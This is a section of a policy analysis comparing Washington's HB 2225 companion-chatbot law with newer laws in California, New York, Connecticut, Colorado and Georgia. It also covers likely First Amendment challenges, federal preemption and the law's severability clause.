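California and New York have since passed laws that protect minors more strongly than HB 2225, mainly because operators there must either check users' ages or treat everyone as a minor. Most of California's new duties do not start until July 2027. Connecticut and Georgia now restrict all eight of the manipulative techniques on Washington's list. HB 2225 is still stronger on a few points, such as its limit on suggestive dialogue.

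### How many states have such laws?

On September 1, 2026, Tobey and colleagues compared the companion chatbot laws of twelve states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

Other counts differ because of their dates and definitions. Eichen and Leong counted 11 states in June, not including Hawaii. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts 12 states but names only 11. In late August, Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed enacted laws in 15 states because it also included Maine, New Hampshire and Utah.

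Campaigners for several new laws have called them the best in the country. Healthier Colorado did so in May. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* promised the "most comprehensive" protections when lawmakers passed SB 1119. In October, the head of Common Sense Media called New York's measure "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", as Levy reported. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Gluck, who analyzes chatbot laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, considers California's and New York's the most comprehensive to date.

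### California's Adam's Law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It keeps the definition of a companion chatbot from the state's earlier law, SB 243, but replaces that law's short list of duties toward known minors.

An operator must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Eichen and Leong explain that an operator whose chatbot runs as an app will largely rely on an age bracket sent by the device's operating system. The operating system collects the age when someone sets up an account, so the check may be only as accurate as the age entered then. If that signal can't establish a user's age, as often happens in a web browser, the operator must meet the standard in California's social media law. Proposed rules under that law accept facial analysis and government identification, but not a user's own statement.

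Washington operators have no duty to check users' ages, so a 15-year-old who enters a birth date that makes him 21 would probably be treated as an adult. In California, an operator could not rely on that birth date alone.

Operators could avoid age checks by protecting everyone, but adults might not like the result. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets four defaults for children, and an operator that protects everyone can't lift them until it actually knows that a user is an adult:

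- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into the next, although 16- and 17-year-olds may have this feature if the operator adds effective safeguards.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts no more than one hour.
- A child can spend no more than two hours a day on all of the operator's chatbots.

Only a parent can change a child's defaults. If no parent links an account, they stay in place.

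The time limits are a much stronger measure than Washington's reminders. A known minor in Washington can chat all evening as long as she gets the reminders, but in California her session would have to end after an hour unless a parent had changed the limit. She could still move to another company's app, because the daily limit applies to each operator separately. California's law also has no exception for a teenager who reaches the limit while describing suicidal thoughts, although the operator would still have to refer her to a crisis service.

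California's Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output. Many resemble the manipulative techniques covered by HB 2225, including excessive praise, simulated romance and requests for gifts. The California law also restricts chatbots' claims to be conscious or capable of emotion, which HB 2225 does not clearly cover.

California's limit on sexual content is weaker than Washington's. It covers "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material, and obscenity is a narrow legal category that excludes work with serious literary or artistic value. A sex scene between two invented characters might be explicit without being obscene, and Washington's limit on sexually explicit content would still cover it.

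### When a child is in imminent danger

California requires more than a referral if an operator determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child. The operator must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect directly with the 988 lifeline or a similar service, or do both. It can notify the parent only if this would not risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child that it is doing so.

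The direct connection resembles the "warm handoff" that researchers have proposed but not yet tested. An operator that offers it does not have to notify a parent at that point. This protects a child who fears a parent, but a caring parent may not hear about the danger. If the operator later learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable.

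The operator must then keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. It must also do so if it notified a parent about the original threat. HB 2225 doesn't require this, although those records could be a family's best evidence in a lawsuit.

### Assessments, audits and lawsuits

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a California operator that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks to them and take measures that reasonably reduce those risks. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe how it tested for each harm and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, explain why.

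Independent auditors will check compliance every two years. The first audits are due by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit, though the attorney general can request the full report for cause.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. Successive digests published by CalMatters (2026) show that they removed a general duty to ensure that chatbots pose no unreasonable risk to minors. They also removed punitive damages and a requirement to send every full audit report to the attorney general.

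Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over violations of most of the safeguards, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. A claim for emotional harm requires serious distress, and a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000.

Under these rules, the 16-year-old who injured himself after a chatbot isolated him from his parents could seek compensation for the injury itself, which HB 2225 does not allow. The 14-year-old who spent $200 on virtual roses lost too little to sue under Adam's Law, but he could try to sue under HB 2225.

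### New York's ban on unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It adds to the notices and crisis protocol the state already required. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars an operator from providing an "unsafe" feature until it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, so an adult who refuses an age check gets the same restricted chatbot as a child.

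The law defines twelve kinds of unsafe feature. They are features that:

- suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, even as a fictional character
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- present its personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- bring up the user's emotions unprompted
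- use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
- deceive minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help from professionals and suitable adults
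- put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

New York's list of prohibitions is much broader than Washington's. If a girl tells a general assistant that she is nervous about a swimming trial, it can't ask her a week later how the trial went. A student can't have a chatbot play a Roman soldier who remembers his childhood, because the soldier is a fictional human. Washington would allow the question and probably the soldier too.

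The law also covers many more chatbots. It applies to any generative AI system that talks in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not it can sustain a relationship. The law exempts some customer-service, research and workplace tools but has no exemption for education. A bot that tells a ninth grader it is her algebra tutor may be claiming a professional relationship with her.

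New York's law does not include Washington's "reasonable measures" standard. An operator could argue that a single compliment was a mistake and not a "design feature", but showing that it had tried to prevent flattery would not be a sufficient defense. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

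The rule on old information may unintentionally keep a chatbot from recognizing that a child is in danger. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he has been cutting himself, and on Tuesday says that he feels worse. The law has no safety exception that would let the chatbot use Monday's conversation. An operator might argue that a separate safety system can use it, but the text does not settle the point. California avoided this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limit on memory.

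The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business group's memo on an earlier version of the bill, called it an effective ban on minors' use of important tools. That overstates the final law, because a chatbot can still explain photosynthesis or correct an essay without offering opinions or feelings. But companies may find it too much trouble to remove every trace of personality and exclude minors instead. Gluck told Levy that the wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

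### Connecticut's law is not a ban

Some accounts of Connecticut's law make it sound stricter than it is. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), published before the governor signed the bill, describes a prohibition on offering minors any AI companion that is foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful behavior. The firm warned that this could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, because developers struggle to rule out any particular output. Tobey and colleagues repeated that description in September.

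As enacted, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) allows an operator to offer minors a companion if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behavior. A chatbot that could flatter a child under unusual prompting is therefore legal if the operator's precautions meet those standards. The act does not identify them, so if most companies take few precautions, an operator could argue that it only has to do the same.

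In other respects, Connecticut's law closely follows Washington's. Its definition of a companion is nearly the same, although it has more exemptions, and its list of manipulative techniques includes all eight of Washington's. But the list is closed, so a new technique would be covered only if it fit one of the eight or another part of the law. The law also restricts romantic and erotic interactions, encouragement of drinking or drug use, and most offers of mental health services.

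Connecticut's safeguards cover anyone whom the operator knows, or has reason to think, is a minor, so a girl who mentions starting ninth grade is more clearly protected there than in Washington. Operators must also offer families tools to manage screen time. Unlike Washington, Connecticut requires the chatbot to make a further referral that follows clinical best practices if a user expresses suicidal thoughts again after a referral.

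### Age estimation in Colorado and Georgia

Colorado's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the law covers publicly available AI systems that primarily simulate human conversation, so it can apply to a chatbot that does not sustain a relationship.

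Under Colorado's law, an operator that knows a user is a minor may not offer points or rewards to encourage use, and must take technically feasible steps against explicit sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. The official summary lists no limits on secrecy or excessive praise. Colorado's law is better than Washington's at identifying minors but appears to protect them from fewer kinds of manipulation.

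Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on August 11, 2026, to clarify these duties. The office planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23 and accept comments until at least October 26, when its formal hearing was due to begin (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026). The rules were therefore still proposals about two months before the law's start date. Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same age-estimation methods will satisfy both the draft rules and California's law.

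Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* requires an age check only before a user can reach a feature that may generate sexually explicit content, so a 14-year-old can open an ordinary companion app without one. The law still protects him if the operator knows or reasonably should have known that he is a minor. Most of the protections also apply if the chatbot is directed or marketed toward minors. Georgia thus combines a trigger like Oregon's with Washington's.

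Georgia's law restricts all eight techniques that Washington's does, as well as unpredictable rewards, such as a prize that appears after a random number of messages. Operators must also have procedures for responding to repeated or severe signs of crisis. But Georgia's definition of a companion chatbot is about as narrow as Oregon's, so the law does not cover a chatbot that never asks unprompted emotional questions. In a letter asking the governor to veto the bill, CCIA (2026) called parts of this definition open-ended and subjective, but for a general assistant, the more likely problem is that the law does not apply.

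### Where Washington still leads or ties

| | Washington | Connecticut | Georgia | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices to minors | Every hour | Every hour, if the chatbot could pass for human | Every hour | "Periodically" | Every three hours |
| Who is protected from claims to be human | All users | All users | Minors | Minors | Anyone not shown to be an adult |
| Eating disorders | Operator must try to identify them | No encouragement of disordered eating by minors | Operator must try to identify related self-harm | No encouragement of disordered eating by minors | No promotion of disordered eating to anyone not shown to be an adult |
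| Who can sue | Attorney general, and people with economic losses | Attorney general | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | Attorney general |
| Start date | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 | Mostly July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

Washington's hourly reminders are no longer unusual. Gluck and Fryc also list an hourly interval for minors in Hawaii, whose law is in effect. Georgia has an hourly rule too, which MultiState missed. Washington's rule is stricter than Connecticut's, which applies only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human and lets operators replace the hourly notice with one that stays on the screen throughout the conversation.

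Tobey and colleagues wrote that Washington goes furthest in regulating chatbots' claims to be human because it protects users of every age. Connecticut's enacted law goes equally far, with the same rule in almost the same words. Covering all ages protects minors even when the operator does not know their age. Georgia's version protects a minor only if the operator knew or should have known that the user was a minor.

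Only Washington and Georgia include eating disorders in the duty to detect a crisis. The other three states restrict what a chatbot may say about disordered eating. The duty to detect is useful because a girl who tells a chatbot that she has not eaten for two days may need a referral more than protection from bad advice. But the explicit bans on encouraging disordered eating fill a gap in Washington's law, which does not clearly cover harmful diet coaching.

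Washington's law allows private lawsuits, as do the laws in California and Oregon, but not those in Connecticut, Georgia and New York. This advantage is limited because a Washington plaintiff must have suffered an economic loss. In Georgia, the attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each knowing violation, with each user and each day counted separately. For a company with many young users, those penalties might be a stronger deterrent than a family's claim for a refund.

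Washington's limit on suggestive dialogue may be the clearest way its law still goes further than California's. Georgia and Connecticut come close to that limit, since Georgia restricts sexual objectification and simulated romance and Connecticut restricts erotic interaction. New York's ban covers sexually explicit conduct, but its other rules would stop most flirting because they would bar the chatbot from claiming a relationship or feelings.

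### Restricting outputs or checking the operator

Washington mainly regulates what a chatbot says, so a parent who finds "Let's not tell your mom about us" on a child's phone can recognize the problem without seeing the company's records. This approach also costs small operators relatively little and does not require adults to prove their age.

Lawmakers must describe harmful behavior in advance, and someone must notice when it happens. Washington's list, for example, does not name the "one more thing" reply. New York restricts far more kinds of output and lets the attorney general add others, which leaves fewer gaps but also restricts more harmless conversation.

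California requires operators to look for problems themselves through risk assessments, which could be especially useful when a company updates its model. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, for example, newer versions of chatbots stopped making referrals sooner than older ones. California requires operators to check for such a change before releasing an update that materially changes how the chatbot performs, while Washington does not.

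An obvious weakness of assessments is that operators write their own. A company might decide that keeping a teenager in a chat for another two minutes does not cause "severe" psychological harm and so needs no fix. Audits should discourage careless assessments, but the revenue threshold will probably exempt many dedicated companion apps until 2032. Australia's regulator found that some of these apps have had no dedicated safety staff, so small companies may need outside scrutiny most.

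Industry groups make the opposite complaint. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found the bill too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network thought it would burden startups disproportionately. The revenue threshold partly addresses the concern about startups, but a startup still has to assess its chatbot, build parental controls and deal with age checks.

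The argument for age checks is that a safeguard for minors doesn't protect a child whom the operator treats as an adult. HB 2225 leaves this gap, while California and New York close much of it with some loss of privacy for users. To limit this loss, New York requires operators to offer more than one method, including one that does not need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It also requires them to delete the information after the check, with exceptions for legal compliance.

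### Which law is now the strongest?

When Washington's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, New York's will have the strongest protections for minors of any in force. It covers more chatbots, restricts more of what they can say and does not depend on children telling the truth about their age. Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon each go further than Washington in some ways but not as far in others.

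California may briefly fall behind all of them. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1. Read literally, the law leaves six months in which California's companion chatbot laws contain no limit on sexual content for minors. The crisis protocol for all users stays in force, as does the duty to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if they might otherwise be misled.

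From July, California's law will probably protect minors best overall. New York will still have tighter limits on conversation, but California will also restrict how long a child can chat, require a response to imminent danger and let an injured child seek compensation. This judgment is based on the written rules because neither state has enforced them yet. It would change if operators' risk assessments turned out to be a formality, or if New York's attorney general wrote regulations that made the state's broad terms easier to apply.

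## Could courts or Congress stop it?

Courts could block parts of HB 2225 for violating the First Amendment, and Congress could override it. The limits on praise, romance and suggestive dialogue are most at risk in court because they restrict what a chatbot may say. Courts are much less likely to block the required notice that a chatbot is artificial. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over HB 2225 or any other state's companion chatbot law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding them.

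### Who might sue?

The most likely challenger is NetChoice, a trade group that represents many of the largest social media companies. Its website, which carries Foster's *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026), lists more than 20 lawsuits against state laws, none labeled as a challenge to a companion chatbot law. Tobey and colleagues counted three such laws in effect by September, so companies have had chances to sue.

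NetChoice would probably raise objections like those in its April testimony against a Minnesota chatbot bill. The testimony criticized vague standards, strict liability (liability even for a careful company) and an expansive definition of "chatbot", and predicted that companies would censor too much or withdraw useful tools (NetChoice, 2026). The complaints about vagueness and breadth would also apply to HB 2225, but the complaint about strict liability mostly would not, because Washington requires only reasonable measures against harmful outputs.

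A company that wants to block HB 2225 before January 1 has little time left, and a judge could hold the delay against it. On July 27, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. It filed nearly three months after the ban became law and days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban, reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

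Frank refused again on September 9, when xAI asked him to suspend the ban during its appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*). CBS News' undated *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that an appeals court put the ban on hold. This probably happened after Frank's second refusal. If so, a company that delays suing can still get a law paused in some cases. A company that sued over HB 2225 in late December would have waited nine months.

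Operators could also wait to be sued and raise the First Amendment as a defense. Even an early victory might not fully protect them, because a court order barring the attorney general from enforcing the law would not automatically stop families from suing under it.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment protects novels, films and video games from most government restrictions. Courts have not settled whether it also protects words that a chatbot generates.

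The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida lawsuit over the death of the 14-year-old Character.ai user. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the family's claims because they challenged expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words produced by a language model should count as expression.

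Conway did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed product liability claims as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Google and Character.ai settled in January 2026, so neither side got a final answer. Her ruling doesn't bind courts in Washington.

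There is good reason to expect chatbot output to have some free-speech protection. Without any, a commentator quoted by Bloomberg Government argued, the government could forbid chatbots to recognize more than two genders or impose its view on other political issues. A court could prevent that by protecting the rights of the people who build chatbots or the people who read their answers, without deciding that software has rights.

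The question was still open in the second half of 2026. In an interview on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), law professor Jeff Kosseff thought Minnesota's ban on fake nude images would be easier to defend than a California law on AI-generated content that a court had largely blocked because it reached political speech. In September, Frank called the constitutional issues in the Minnesota case "complex", according to MPR News (2026). Washington would be unwise to rely on a court finding that chatbot output isn't speech.

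### What the warning-label cases suggest about notices

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. HB 2225 makes operators tell users that a chatbot is artificial, so the closest precedents are lawsuits over state laws that require social media companies to display health warnings.

Those cases often depend on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it, and most laws fail. A much easier test, named after the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, applies when a law requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. The requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

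In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked a state requirement that social media platforms give minors information about the effects of using them. He ruled on November 6, 2025, before the requirement took effect. Colorado Public Radio's *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025) reports that he accepted the state's compelling interest in telling young people about the risks of excessive use, but found that the warnings involved matters of "significant social, political, and scientific concern" and were not merely commercial. Goldman's *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional* (2025) explains that the judge therefore rejected the *Zauderer* test, applied strict scrutiny and found that the law failed it.

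Colorado appealed with the support of Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia. Its attorney general dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the law. Martínez's ruling therefore remains in place, but no appeals court has endorsed his reasoning.

NetChoice is relying on that ruling elsewhere. On November 13, 2026, it sued over a New York law that requires warnings about addictive social media features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label law*). The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as HB 2225. NetChoice argues that the law forces companies "to speak the state's preferred message" (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). A similar Minnesota law was on hold in July while the courts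 considered it (Hoggard, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*).

The case to watch for Washington is in California, where NetChoice sued in October over AB 56, another warning-label law (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*). Both states are in the Ninth Circuit, so a ruling by that federal appeals court would bind federal judges in Seattle.

### Why Washington's notice is different

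Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, and a company required to post a health warning about its own product may sincerely think the warning is wrong. Washington requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial, which nobody disputes. It also lets them choose their own words, whereas Foster describes New York's warnings as scripted by the state.

Colorado's attorney general told the appeals court that his state's law belonged to a long tradition of rules that keep commercial speech accurate, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Urges Court To Reinstate Social Media Warnings*. Washington could make that argument more convincingly. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit applied the *Zauderer* test and let stand a Berkeley ordinance that made shops tell customers about federal guidelines on cellphone radiation. A statement that a chatbot is not human is simpler and less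 alarming than the Berkeley notice.

An operator would still have some reasonable objections. A court might decide that the easier test doesn't apply, because a companion chatbot's conversation isn't an advertisement. The hourly notice also interrupts fiction, and a theater would have a strong complaint if the state made it stop a play every hour to announce that the characters were played by actors.

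Washington lawmakers made the notice harder to defend by removing the condition that a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. An operator could argue that California's former rule for all users, which kept that condition, would prevent confusion with less compelled speech. It could also cite Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. These points would matter a lot under strict scrutiny but much less under *Zauderer*. The opening notice will probably survive, but the hourly repetition is somewhat more vulnerable.

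The law may be easier to defend in court because it doesn't require a break reminder. "You should take a break" is advice, which makes it closer to the messages Martínez blocked than the factual statement "This is an AI."

Operators must also publish their crisis protocols and referral counts. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the requirement forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A count of hotline referrals is much less controversial. A duty to give a suicidal user a hotline number should be even easier to defend, since the number is factual and the state's interest is obvious.

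### The limits on what a chatbot says

A court has to read a chatbot's messages to decide whether the chatbot flirted with a child or praised her too much. Rules that require such a reading restrict speech based on its content, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to them if the speech is protected.

The limit on sexually explicit content has the most support in earlier cases. Since 1968, the Supreme Court has let states keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, even when adults may have it. In 2025, it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. But material is obscene for minors only if, among other things, it lacks serious value for them. HB 2225 has no exception for material with serious value, and "suggestive dialogue" may include mild innuendo that is far from obscene. A court might therefore uphold the limit on explicit content but block the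 one on suggestive dialogue.

The limits on romance and praise are harder to defend. The commentator quoted by Bloomberg Government compared chatbot cases to *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The justices refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children and found that research on violent games showed correlation but not causation.

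Washington has a similar problem with its evidence. Its legislative findings cite no research, the surveys show only correlations, and De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative goodbyes only on adults. The state could answer that a companion chatbot, unlike a video game, can learn a child's name, remember her quarrel with a friend and ask her to come back tomorrow. That difference is real, but the state would still have to prove that the limits are necessary.

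Some of the eight techniques are easier to restrict than others. When a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that their relationship will end unless he buys virtual roses, it is making a sales pitch, which courts give states more room to regulate. A chatbot's false claim to be human also resembles consumer deception, at least when a child sincerely asks whether it is human. The rule is harder to defend when it stops a chatbot from playing a Roman soldier for someone who requested the scene.

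A court applying strict scrutiny to the limits on romance or flattery would ask whether the state could protect minors while restricting less speech. An operator might suggest parental controls or rules against lonely-sounding notifications as alternatives. A judge might expect lawmakers to try parental controls first, even though they do little for a child whose parents never turn them on. The Reason Foundation's complaint that the terms are vague would also become a constitutional argument, because companies tend to block lawful speech when they can't tell where the limit is.

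HB 2225 doesn't require age checks, which are a common target of lawsuits. In June 2026, a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age-verification and parental-consent rules for social media because they probably violated the rights of users and companies (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*). NetChoice has challenged New York's SAFE for Kids Act on First Amendment grounds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

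Courts do not always side with the companies. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. In a post collected in Masnick and Gellis' *netchoice*, Masnick argued that the judges relied on horror stories and ignored evidence that social media's effects are more complicated. A judge who accepted Ohio's argument might be sympathetic to Washington's, but the Ohio decision doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit.

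### The state's best reply

Washington's strongest argument is that the law regulates how companies design and sell a product, not what anyone may think or say. An operator decides whether its app sends messages to absent users, rewards spending or tells a child to stay when she says goodnight. It may make those choices to keep her using the app. On this view, the state can regulate an unfair commercial practice even when the practice is carried out through words.

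The *Garcia* ruling gives this argument some support because Conway separated the app's design from its ideas. The text of HB 2225 also supports it, because several of its examples cover only outputs "designed to" create attachment, isolation or longer use, and section 6 makes violations unfair or deceptive acts in trade. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also relied on their deceptive-practices laws, as Zweifel-Keegan explains.

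Those suits are easier to defend, however, because they concern what OpenAI told customers about its product, while HB 2225 also restricts what the product itself says. Lawmakers cannot settle the constitutional question by classifying a chatbot's compliments as a trade practice, and a judge would probably treat the restriction on "excessive praise" as a rule about content, whatever its purpose. The design argument is strongest for notifications and purchases and weakest for romance in a story a teenager asked for.

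### Trump's executive order

Federal law can displace state law (preemption), but a president cannot do this alone. In December 2025, President Trump instead signed an executive order telling federal agencies to put pressure on states.

According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to list problematic laws and threatened to restrict some federal grants, including broadband money, to states that have them. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

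HB 2225 seems to fit that assurance. Its limits on manipulation protect children, and its notices to adults protect consumers. But the order makes an exception for child safety in its instructions for drafting a federal law, not in the part that creates the task force. The assurance is therefore a policy the administration could change. If it did, the task force would still need to persuade a judge that HB 2225 violated the Constitution or an existing federal law.

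By mid-June 2026, the White House had not indicated that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. The order also did not deter states from introducing AI bills. Gluck told the Associated Press that there were more in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans.

### Bills in Congress

Unlike the president, Congress could override HB 2225. The administration published a framework urging Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with the administration's approach and to pass protections for children. ABC News reported in June that a bipartisan draft in the House had met "withering criticism" from key members of both parties.

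If Congress passed a general AI law, the effect on HB 2225 would depend on the federal law's exceptions. An exception for child safety would probably preserve the hourly notices and the limits on sexual content and manipulation. It might not preserve the three-hour notices or the crisis protocol, which apply to users of every age. Losing them could also hurt minors, because a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date relies on the safeguards for everyone.

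A federal bill on children's online safety could threaten HB 2225 more directly, since it might replace the rules that such an exception would protect. In May 2026, 44 attorneys general opposed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757). They warned that it would broadly preempt state laws on online harms to minors, including harms from AI chatbots, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison and bipartisan coalition oppose KIDS Act* (2026). If they read the bill correctly, it could displace the parts of HB 2225 that protect minors. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, said Congress should instead pass a law with a meaningful duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harming users.

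As introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. It would not necessarily displace HB 2225, because a company could obey both the federal ban and Washington's rules. But if the ban worked, few minors would be left on companion apps for Washington's limits to protect. HB 2225 could still apply to general assistants that fell outside the federal definition.

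### What the severability clause would save

Unlike Oregon's law, HB 2225 has a severability clause (Section 8). If a court finds one provision invalid, or invalid as applied to some people or circumstances, the rest of the law stays in force. Gluck points out that such clauses could be particularly important for chatbot laws because parts of those laws may face First Amendment or preemption challenges.

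A court can block part of a law and leave the rest in force, as the Nebraska ruling did. The judge blocked the age checks and parental consent but kept the requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's posts and messages. In Washington, a court could block the limit on suggestive dialogue and keep the one on sexually explicit content. It could also rule that the limit on romance cannot be applied to school plays or other fiction, but can still be enforced against a chatbot that tells a 13-year-old it is her boyfriend.

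The three-hour notices, the safeguards for minors and the crisis protocol are in separate sections, and each can work without the others. The hourly notices share a section with the limits on content but do not depend on them. The list of manipulative techniques would be harder to divide. A court could remove "excessive praise" and leave the other seven examples, but all eight depend on the undefined phrase "manipulative engagement techniques". If a judge found that phrase too vague, the state would have to argue that the clearer examples, such as asking for gifts or encouraging secrecy, could be enforced without it.

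The clause would help less against a federal law that overrode every state rule on chatbots and minors, because a court cannot save provisions that Congress has overridden. If such a law covered only minors, Washington might keep its three-hour notices and crisis protocol but lose all of section 4, which contains the protections BakerHostetler called the strongest.
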